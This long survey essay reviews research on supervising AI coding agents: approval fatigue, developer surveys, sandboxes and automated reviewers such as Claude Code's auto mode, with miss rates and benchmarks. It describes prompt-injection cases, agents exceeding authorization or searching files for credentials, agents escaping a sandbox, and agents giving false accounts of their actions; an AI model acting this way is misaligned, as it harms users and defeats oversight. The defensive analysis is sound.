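*Oversight Has a Capacity* treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. A developer may answer carefully when an agent asks for approval five times a day, but gets into the habit of clicking "approve" when it asks 300 times. The paper relies on modelling and did not measure fatigue in people, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what fewer prompts might achieve.

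Suppose a filter shows the developer only the riskiest requests, so the developer keeps catching dangerous ones at the early-session rate of 17% instead of 5%. If the filter wrongly let through 70% of all dangerous requests, the developer would see the other 30% and catch 17% of those, or about 5% of the total. Even this poor filter would do no worse than showing every request to a tired developer, and a good one would do much better. The estimate assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline in the catch rate, which Anthropic's experiment did not establish.

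Wang and colleagues argue that people must keep making some of these decisions because a request rarely includes all the relevant information. The instruction "fix this bug" doesn't specify which database the developer wants left alone, and a more capable model would still lack that information unless someone provided it.

Their argument from industry practice is now weaker. In April 2026, all 21 products they counted kept people involved, which they took as evidence that full automation was unreliable. Cursor and Claude Code have since made automated review their recommended or default setting. The argument about missing knowledge still holds, but it supports asking about things only the developer knows, not prompting for every command.

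One good time to ask developers for approval is when the agent presents a plan. The high rejection rate shows that people use the opportunity, and correcting a plan takes less effort than undoing the work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 48 people confirmed an agent's work either at intermediate points or only at the end. Intermediate checks shortened the tasks by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The experiment measured efficiency rather than security, but it shows that well-timed checks can save time even when there is no attacker.

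An agent may depart from a plan that the developer has approved. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. An injection that arrives after approval can change the agent's behavior, so the plan needs something to enforce it, such as a sandbox or a firm rule.

Irreversible actions are the other obvious place for developers to look closely. Suppose a request to delete a live database has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a mistake that would cost $50,000. A developer who spends a minute checking it, worth $1.33 at $80 an hour, and catches half of such mistakes avoids an average loss of $25. For a routine test command with a one in a million chance of the same loss, a ten-second glance costs 22 cents and, if it catches 5% of mistakes, saves a quarter of a cent. These numbers are invented,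 but even if they changed a lot, checking the deletion would still be worthwhile and checking the test command would not.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, in the same post that reports the poor results for human reviewers. In its March account, it also described automated review as a possible step backward for someone who approves every action carefully. The August experiment measured typical attention during routine work, so it can't show how well an expert reviews a single request to change a live system. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on expert review of such requests.

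People seem to ration the attention they give to checking an AI's work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, but they commonly evaluated only the visible result, and some did not notice that they had stopped checking. In a survey of developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of those who reviewed code carefully said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

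### Code review after agents arrive

Code review becomes a more important safeguard when developers stop approving individual commands, so it matters whether working with agents makes them laxer reviewers.

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents began contributing there. After agents arrived, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. The change is therefore weak evidence that agents make developers complacent, and Awan concludes that it reflects a wider trend in software development.

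Awan also did not find that developers put in less effort. Their testing improved slightly, and their pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. The longer descriptions are weak evidence of diligence, since an agent can write them.

The comparison can rule out only an effect of visible agents. Developers in the other repositories may have used AI privately, so AI could have contributed to the decline in both groups. The study measured how people reviewed but not how many flaws they missed, and faster reviews aren't necessarily worse.

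For a team that depends on review, whether its reviewers still catch problems matters more than the cause of the trend. Many developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and an agent may have written those tests too. A team could check its reviewers much as Anthropic checked its testers, by occasionally adding a known flaw to a pull request that cannot reach users and recording whether anyone objects.

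## What developers say about risk and supervision

Few developers write down a threat model, but most have an informal one. They fear some actions more than others and watch for those. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct these models. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then turned the recurring answers into a survey that 115 people completed. Eight of the 115 said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the answers about permissions come from the other 107.

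The participants were volunteers from professional networks and social media, and more than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The percentages therefore describe this group rather than developers in general.

### How developers judge a permission request

When participants judged a request, they usually considered its type along with how much it could affect, whether they could undo it, whether it fit the task, and where the agent was running.

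| Request or circumstance | Response | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| An isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly limited scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| A tool or vendor they trust | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| A request that doesn't match the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
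| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Far more people were wary of deletion than ruled it out, perhaps because they can often restore a deleted file. One interviewee kept backups and used Git so they could restore files. The same person had seen an agent ask to delete the entire C drive, though the agent was working in a confined environment.

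These criteria work fairly well against accidents, because an agent that oversteps its task often asks to do something too broad, destructive or off topic. They work less well against an attacker, who can choose an action that looks acceptable. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's setup guide and then asks to run a script in the project folder. The scope looks small, Git can restore the folder, and the developer did ask the agent to set up the project. Only the surroundings give a reason to refuse, because the script would run on a laptop that holds the developer's keys. A developer who relied on the other three criteria would approve the script, which could then send one of those keys to the attacker.

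Permission settings have a similar weakness. Jha and colleagues point out that fixed permissions apply to an action in the same way whether the developer requested it or malicious content triggered it. They want an agent's authority to depend on where the instruction came from, but consider this an open problem. For now, most developers come closest to checking an instruction's source when they check whether the request fits the task.

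### Why read-only access is not always safe

The survey asked developers to compare reading with other requests, so the 98.1% figure doesn't prove that they consider reading safe. Their answer is reasonable as a comparison, since reading a file doesn't change it. But reading can cause harm, depending on what the file contains and what else the agent may do.

Private information can leave the machine as part of the prompt, as credentials did before the Cursor incident. Most respondents said they would never give an agent sensitive data, but an agent with permission to read a project folder can normally read any password files in it, unless the developer has excluded them.

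The other danger is prompt injection. Hidden instructions can make an agent that only reads files do little more than mislead the developer. But Liu and colleagues warn that if the agent can also run commands, reading something that looks harmless can lead it to run a harmful command.

Developers seem to pay much less attention to what an agent reads than to what it changes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, while 26.2% said they watched which files the agent read. A developer might therefore examine a command closely without seeing the text that led the agent to propose it.

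Judging by reversibility can also make reading look safer than it is, because nobody can take back a leaked password.

Developers could let an agent read their own team's code freely, after removing any secrets, and limit what it can do once it has read a stranger's files. They then wouldn't have to approve every read by hand, which would be exhausting.

### How developers supervise agents

Most survey respondents combined several kinds of supervision. About half (50.5%) set limits beforehand, 69.2% interrupted or redirected an agent when necessary, and 52.3% checked the result afterward. Some respondents (40.2%) reported letting agents run with little active monitoring. To work out what an agent had done, 73.9% of all 115 respondents said they reviewed its changes themselves, 67.0% read its logs or reasoning traces, and 39.1% used another tool or agent.

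Earlier interviews suggested that developers watched agents less. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers rarely followed an agent live and put most of their effort into reviewing finished work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers divided work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Those who noticed trouble partway through often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Redirecting the agent didn't always help, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

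The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Somebody who interrupts an agent "when necessary" may check on it only now and then. The studies were also a year apart, and agents took on longer tasks in that time. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which is closer to the newer result.

The most common reason for intervening in that survey, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half (51%) had stepped in because it changed more than they had asked, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who watch an agent therefore seem to be looking mainly for wasted work, so they may miss a harmful action that doesn't disrupt the task.

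The limits developers set beforehand ranged from detailed rules to none. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default mode and had barely looked at the settings, and a third used an agent that a different team had configured.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found similar improvised rules among 15 software engineers. One had revoked the agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made unwanted changes. The engineers had devised such rules without formal guidance from their employers.

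How much freedom an agent gets seems to depend more on the developer than on the type of work. Wu and colleagues asked respondents how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, including testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% came from other sources, such as the way one person treats particular activities. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions. Otherwise, the security of a shared project may depend on its least cautious member.

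Supervision also becomes less strict with experience. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable. A good record is useful evidence about ordinary mistakes, but weak evidence about how an agent responds to attacks. In the earlier worked example, 1 task in 10,000 involved malicious material. At that rate, there is a 99% chance that 100 successful tasks in a row included no attack, so the agent would probably not have been tested against one.

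### What developers cannot see

Almost half of the interviewees said they understood an agent's behavior only partly or not at all. Survey respondents were more confident, and 73.0% said they understood it fully. But 62.6% also doubted whether agents did what they reported doing, so at least 41 of the 115 respondents gave both answers. Interviewees were confident about what they could observe, such as changes to files, but less sure how the agent made decisions or used their data.

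Parallel work is particularly hard to follow. Some agents divide a task among sub-agents, which work at the same time and report back. One interviewee said it was impossible to see what the sub-agents were doing or what instructions they were using. If a sub-agent reads a malicious file, the developer may see only the main agent's summary of the results.

Turning off permission prompts can make an agent harder to follow, because the prompts also show the developer what it is doing. One interviewee found individual requests easy to understand but, after bypassing the prompts, was no longer sure what the agent was doing.

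Even refusing a request can leave the developer uncertain. One interviewee was using Codex to find a fault and refused several of its requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a developer who doesn't let an agent open a password file may want it to continue without that file, or may want it to avoid anything that requires the password.

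More information about an agent's work would help developers only if they had time to use it. In the survey, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, but 42.1% said they sometimes skipped its reasoning because of fatigue, lack of time or too much information. The reasoning can also be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that about 10% of the time, an agent explained its actions falsely but with complete confidence.

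A record of an agent's actions would be useful even to developers who don't read it every day. If a team learns that a key leaked a week ago, it can search the record for the session that read the key. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

### The threats developers name and the ones they miss

Concerns have changed as assistants have gained new abilities. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 and analyzed 190 Reddit posts and comments. The professionals worried mainly about the quality of generated code and about confidential data leaving their company. Some also feared poisoned training data, and a few saw the assistant itself as a possible malicious dependency. Security rarely came up on Reddit, where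 only two posts and no comments focused on it.

Those priorities made sense when most assistants produced text for a developer to copy. Many interviewees protected their data by taking code from the assistant but never giving it their own. That precaution is hard to keep with a coding agent, which has to read the project to change it.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *"My productivity is boosted, but ..."*, sorted the topics in 361 reviews of coding assistants from an extension marketplace, where nobody had asked reviewers about security. Productivity came up 83 times and excessive permissions three times. Security and privacy together accounted for 12 mentions, or 1.6% of all mentions. Reviewers were describing how well a product worked, so the few mentions of security don't prove that they were unconcerned about it.

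In newer studies, developers express more concern about what agents do. When Wu and colleagues gave developers a list of risks, 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets, 64% about excessive permissions and 62% about unsafe commands. Developers still worry about the code itself. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), the most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 people), losing their own understanding of the code (12) and security vulnerabilities (10).

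Hidden instructions don't appear among the concerns that Salerno and colleagues report. This is weaker evidence of ignorance than it may seem, because the researchers based the survey's answer options on the interviews. To raise a threat that no interviewee had mentioned, respondents had to write it in. Some may have known about prompt injection without thinking of it when answering questions about permissions.

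For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers in China. Only one had a background in security or privacy. One of the 28 mentioned prompt injection without being asked, comparing it to older attacks on databases. Eleven didn't know about threats such as model evasion, in which an attacker designs an input to fool a model, or reverse engineering of a model, even when asked directly. Many were more concerned about wrong answers and harmful content.

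These developers build their own agent products, such as learning tools for children, so they don't represent people who use coding assistants. Few had any training in how agents can fail, and many regarded their work as a hobby or an experiment. That may explain why the count is low even among people who build agents.

Most of the attacks they recognized came from users. Eight knew that someone could write messages to manipulate an agent or extract private information from it. One had seen a viewer get an AI character to start meowing by posting a comment. A developer who expects attacks in user messages may not expect them in files that the agent opens.

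Developers in several of these studies saw files mainly as something that could leak. One engineer interviewed by Bappy and colleagues advised being careful about "what you feed the AI", meaning client details, security keys and system design. The same advice would help with untrusted files if developers also asked who wrote them.

Developers find accidents easier to imagine than data theft, often because they have seen one. An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace and asking it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. One of the independent developers worried that an agent that couldn't finish its task might look for database credentials in local files, much as an agent did in Anthropic's incident log. Data theft is easier to overlook, so developers have fewer chances to learn about it from experience.

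### When concern does not change behavior

Bappy and colleagues also watched engineers work. After an interview about security, 14 of the 15 completed at least one programming task with Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could build a feature, start a new project or fix a bug. The instructions didn't mention security, so the researchers could see whether the engineers would raise it themselves.

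None of the 14 participants included a security requirement in their first prompt, even though the interview had just drawn their attention to the subject. The paper gives the number who left it out as 12 in one passage and 14 everywhere else.

Only two engineers caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the generated code would let any user change another user's profile. The other found further weaknesses by asking the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The two had started their careers at different stages of AI adoption, and experience didn't reliably predict who would find a problem.

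This small study was about insecure code rather than dangerous agent actions, and the code would never reach real users. One engineer who was satisfied with the result said it wouldn't have been good enough at work. The study still shows that people can know about a risk and fail to act on it minutes later. It also shows that an informal threat model can change suddenly, as when one engineer realized during the session that the agent could run scripts and found this alarming.

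Knowing about incidents doesn't seem to make developers more careful either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

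If awareness of incidents were enough to make developers cautious, the results should have pointed the other way. But they don't show that learning about incidents makes developers careless, because people who give agents more freedom may see more go wrong. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible.

Surveys are good evidence of which actions people fear, how they explain their decisions and what they would like to change, but weaker evidence of how carefully they behave. Most people want to appear responsible, so an admission of carelessness is more believable than a claim of care. The true share who have grown less careful is probably higher than the 33.6% who admitted it, as Salerno and colleagues also suspect. The 47.7% who said they read requests carefully is probably an overestimate.

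The answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. In the same survey, 70.1% of the 107 respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 24 of them must have said this without also saying that they read requests carefully.

In practice, only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If 47.7% of those testers had also been careful readers, and only they had refused, fewer than three in ten of the careful readers would have refused the command. The comparison is rough because the two groups faced different situations, but it suggests that many people who believe they read requests carefully would still approve a dangerous one.

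Developers' behavior can also be a misleading guide to what they want. A developer who approves the same kind of request 50 times may want the agent to stop asking, or may be tired or late for a deadline. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against tools that treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. To find out what developers want, a tool would have to ask them separately, when they aren't trying to finish something else.

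### What would persuade developers to supervise less

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, such as getting the work right and checking it. But 59% asked for firm limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them.

Many developers would also like agents to ask for approval less often but at better moments. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig*, 11 preferred to check in at key milestones, and two preferred to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

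Salerno and colleagues found that 56.1% of their respondents wanted finer control over what agents could access or do. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly. Such limits could also protect developers from threats they haven't thought of, including instructions hidden in files.

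## Tests of isolation and automated review

Isolation and automated review can both take over work that permission prompts leave to a tired developer. Many products offer both, but they fail for different reasons, so they need separate tests.

### What a sandbox restricts

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a sandbox for agents should set explicit limits on files, network connections and credentials. Suppose an agent runs a project's tests, and one test contains a stranger's code that looks for passwords and sends them out over the network. The harness starts the tests as usual, but the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to every program the test command launches.

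When the code tries to open or change a file, the operating system checks the file's location against those rules. Claude Code's built-in sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the workspace, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The stranger's code therefore can't change the developer's login settings, though it may still be able to read a key. If it tries to send the key away, the sandbox blocks the connection, because by default it allows connections only to approved addresses. The strictest arrangement keeps the key outside the sandbox, where the code can't read it.

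*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, shows how much their isolation differs. Codex keeps a project's Git folder and agent settings folders read-only, even where the agent may edit everything around them, because changes there could affect commands that later run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, and OpenCode has no sandbox and relies on permission rules.

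### Built-in sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Anthropic's current documentation lists several ways to isolate Claude Code, from a sandbox around individual commands to a separate virtual machine. The main technical difference between them is whether the agent shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices for every program.

| Type | What separates the agent from the computer | Main cost | Example |
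|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Rules that the shared kernel enforces on ordinary programs | Some commands fail until the developer adjusts the rules | Codex, Claude Code |
| Container | Its own view of files and programs, on a shared kernel | Installing the project's tools again inside | Terok |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel | Starting a second system and sharing files with it | Claude Cowork |

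Escaping from a virtual machine is usually harder than escaping from a container, because a virtual machine has its own kernel, and a flaw in that kernel doesn't give the agent control of the host computer. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers virtual machines stronger than containers but leaves open how they compare with built-in sandboxes, because that depends on the threat model. None of the three is certain to contain an agent, and Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that escaped from a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

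Built-in sandboxes are the quickest to start. *Sandlock* (2026) reports a delay of about 5 milliseconds for one of them, too short for a developer to notice.

A sandbox's protection also depends on which program can grant exceptions. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a hurried approval can let a command run unprotected. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, inside a virtual machine, with nothing outside that could grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't tell the user what was wrong, so Anthropic moved the agent's control program out of the virtual machine and left only code execution there.

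### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

Vyskočil and colleagues built Terok, an open-source environment that runs each task in its own container. A firewall outside the container controls outgoing connections, and a vault adds the real keys to approved requests. Prasakis's sandbox, SideKernel, does the same for the key Claude Code uses to reach its model.

Hiding the model's key does not protect the developer's other secrets. Of the five sandboxes that Prasakis managed to test, only Docker Sandboxes had a built-in store for secrets such as database passwords. A developer using one of the others would have to withhold those secrets from the agent or accept that it can read them.

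When an agent must hold a key, the damage from a theft depends on what the key opens and how long it works. A key that opens ten repositories for a week exposes far more than one that opens a single repository for an hour. Limiting what the key opens is more dependable than limiting how long it works, because an automated attack can copy a repository within minutes, before even a one-hour key expires, but can't copy a repository that the key doesn't open.

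Claude Cowork gives each session a token with reduced rights. The user or company can revoke that token without affecting the user's own login, which makes it easier to cut off the agent on suspicion alone.

### What isolation saves and costs

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced Claude Code's sandbox and reported that it reduced permission prompts by 84%. A developer who used to answer 60 prompts a day would see about ten. At ten seconds each, this saves roughly eight minutes, plus any time the agent would have spent waiting. The 84% figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Vyskočil and colleagues explain which risks each part of Terok addresses but report no attack tests.

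Many developers use coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 people who used coding agents (38.2%) used a sandbox, and 35 had never tried one. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. A third of the sample worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary developers may be lower.

Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

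Network limits can also break the agent. When Gore put Claude Code in a third-party sandbox, it could not reach its model until Gore also approved the addresses of a monitoring company. Codex had its own network filter, which conflicted with the sandbox's, so Gore had to test Codex without network filtering.

An agent can also leak data through a connection that the developer has approved. Outsiders reported a flaw to Anthropic in which instructions hidden in a file led Claude Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own token. It concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there. For instance, a developer who approves a code-hosting site for downloads may also let the agent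 publish there.

The agent's work has to leave the sandbox eventually. If the agent writes harmful code into a shared project folder and the developer later runs it in an ordinary terminal, it has all the developer's permissions. Terok gives the agent a separate copy of the repository, and nothing reaches the team's version until the developer forwards it. The developer makes fewer decisions this way, but each one covers more code. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that checking this work isn't easy, especially if the agent has tried to hide something.

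### How automated review reaches a decision

Claude Code's auto mode is the automated reviewer with the most published detail. Anthropic explains that the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the results of earlier actions or the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. As a result, if the agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

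Each action that needs review goes through up to two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check blocks the action, the model reviews it again, reasoning step by step. In a test on real activity at Anthropic, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. The second stage also cleared some dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate on real overreach from 6.6% to 17%.

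The reviewer has more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data or sending it out, weakening security (by switching off logs, for example), running code from untrusted sources, and bypassing review on shared systems. By August 2026 Anthropic had added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, including sending secrets outside. To take one of these actions, the developer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto mode also suspends any standing rule broad enough to allow every Python program, since such a rule would bypass the reviewer.

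Claude Code returns control to the developer after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, as in a scheduled job, it stops instead. A repository can't use its own settings file to switch on auto mode or bypass mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Gusto, a payroll company and Anthropic customer, found that the reviewer had blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Although Anthropic regards this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, false alarms could explain it. If the reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

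### Miss rates in Anthropic's tests

The 17% comes from 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to clean up a pull request, for example, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

The reviewer did better when the danger was obvious. For example, it missed 5.7% of the artificial attempts to send data out. In the tester study, its 89% block rate didn't decline as sessions got longer.

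Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to spend two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats and many other kinds of failure. After studying the successful attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

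Anthropic had seen some of those attacks, which could have inflated the result. A separate set that it had never seen provides better evidence. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If 12 of 100 attacks got through before, about eight would get through afterwards, made up of six of the original 12 and roughly two new ones. Anthropic didn't report whether the improved reviewer also blocked more harmless actions.

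### Ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues found far higher miss rates in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 ambiguous requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an old job when colleagues have jobs with similar names. The researchers decided in advance which targets each request covered, then ran Claude Code in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

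The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond the user's authorization. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because it doesn't review edits to files in the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 changes (36.8%). It missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions | Miss rate |
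|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Not published | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overreach at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| AmPermBench, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |

Ji and colleagues think their result is consistent with Anthropic's 17% because the two tests covered very different tasks. AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the reviewer can't see the list of jobs that would show who owns which. The test therefore concentrates on questions of consent, which also caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

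The way Anthropic collected its 52 actions probably lowered its figure too. Each came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest kind for a reviewer to catch.

AmPermBench probably overstates the danger of file edits. It represented cloud storage and computing jobs as files in the project folder, so editing a line could count as destroying someone's data. In an ordinary project, the developer could usually undo such an edit with Git. The benchmark's result for file edits applies more directly to teams that control live systems through project files.

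Ji and colleagues ran each request once, in April 2026, on a version of auto mode that Anthropic has since changed, so their figures are a poor estimate of today's average miss rate. However, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes underspecified instructions as common in operations work. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the miss rate showed no clear trend as wording became more explicit. It was 80.8% for the most explicit requests and 87.8% for the vaguest.

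### Testing a command before approving it

A reviewer that reads only the text of a command has the same problem as a developer looking at a short prompt: it can't see what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* tests a remedy called CAPER, which combines isolation with review:

1. CAPER saves a copy of the agent's container, which has no network access.
2. It runs the proposed command there and records which files change, which secrets the command reads and where it tries to connect.
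3. A reviewing model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay. If it doesn't, CAPER restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The researchers wrote 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly damaged files, and paired each with a task that looked the same but used a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% with CAPER. On a broader set of 682 tasks, which covered harms such as leaked credentials and weakened security settings, the harm rate was 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with CAPER. The researchers had replaced Anthropic's reviewing model with one from OpenAI, so these figures compare the two designs and don't measure the product that developers use.

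The report of effects also reduced false alarms. The model behind CAPER blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when it was given only the conversation and the command, and 1.0% when it was also given the report. The trial run added about half a second to each approved command.

CAPER's developers ran the comparison themselves, and the tests included no attacker who knew about CAPER and tried to defeat it. The method also can't test an action that needs a real outside service, such as a change to a cloud database, without a convincing substitute for that service.

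### What flagged sessions can show

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting records from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested.

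These are shares of flagged sessions, which is not the same as the risk of using each mode. The risk that a session is both flagged and seriously harmful is

P(flagged and harmful) = P(flagged) × P(harmful | flagged)

Anthropic published only the share of flagged sessions that were harmful, which was 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Those figures don't show which mode is riskier, because the risk also depends on how often sessions are flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. There would then be 63 harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would look worse. Auto mode has the lower risk only if its sessions are flagged less than about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions.

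The flagging rates could well differ. For example, if the safety systems flag attempts that the reviewer has already blocked, auto mode would have many flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened. The comparison also leaves out harm in sessions that the systems didn't flag. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it, perhaps for different work.

The comparison still provides evidence that staged tests can't, because it covers developers doing real work with something to lose. Among sessions that looked suspicious, those in auto mode ended in serious harm less often.

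### Activity logs and alerts

A log of an agent's activity can record the commands it ran, the files it changed and the addresses it contacted. Terok's firewall logs outgoing connections, and Docker Sandboxes lists every domain an agent has reached. An alert notifies someone when a particular event occurs. After Anthropic staff discussed a working malicious prompt in an internal chat, they added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if one of the company's agents read it.

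Anthropic warns that when a malicious instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call". A developer might recognize the destination as wrong, but nothing in the entry marks the call as an attack.

Strong isolation can make detection harder. Companies often run security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer, but it can't monitor what happens inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but this doesn't replace live monitoring.

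Detecting harm late is useful if someone can still reverse it or stop it from growing. The tests of CAPER included a version of the file system proposed by Zhong and colleagues that showed the agent its changes after each command and let it undo them. When the danger was damaged files, 35.3% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for an agent with no safeguard. On the broader set, which included leaked credentials, the rates were 21.2% with the file system and 19.7% with no safeguard, so undoing changes gave no measurable benefit. As *Shall We Approve?* points out, nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it.

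An alert can still limit what a thief does next. A stolen key remains useful for

T = min(time until it expires, time until someone notices and revokes it)

If a key lasts 30 days and its owner reads the logs once a week, a thief may be able to use it for up to seven days. An alert cuts this to two hours if someone revokes the key within that time. If the key expires after an hour, revoking it at two hours doesn't reduce the thief's access, but the alert still gives the developer a reason to look for other damage.

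### Distributing safeguards with the agent

Few developers will assemble all these safeguards themselves. In July 2026, Gore tested whether a company could deliver them as part of the agent, using a modified version of Pi, an open-source agent. A single command installed the modified agent with a sandbox, a scanner for skills and a ban on certain deletion commands. Gore ran 23 tests on it and on unmodified Pi, Claude Code and Codex, scoring one point for a pass and half a point for a mixed result.

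| Agent | Score without added safeguards | Score with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.9% | 87.0% |
| Codex | 45.7% | 69.6% |
| Pi | 52.3% | 78.3% |

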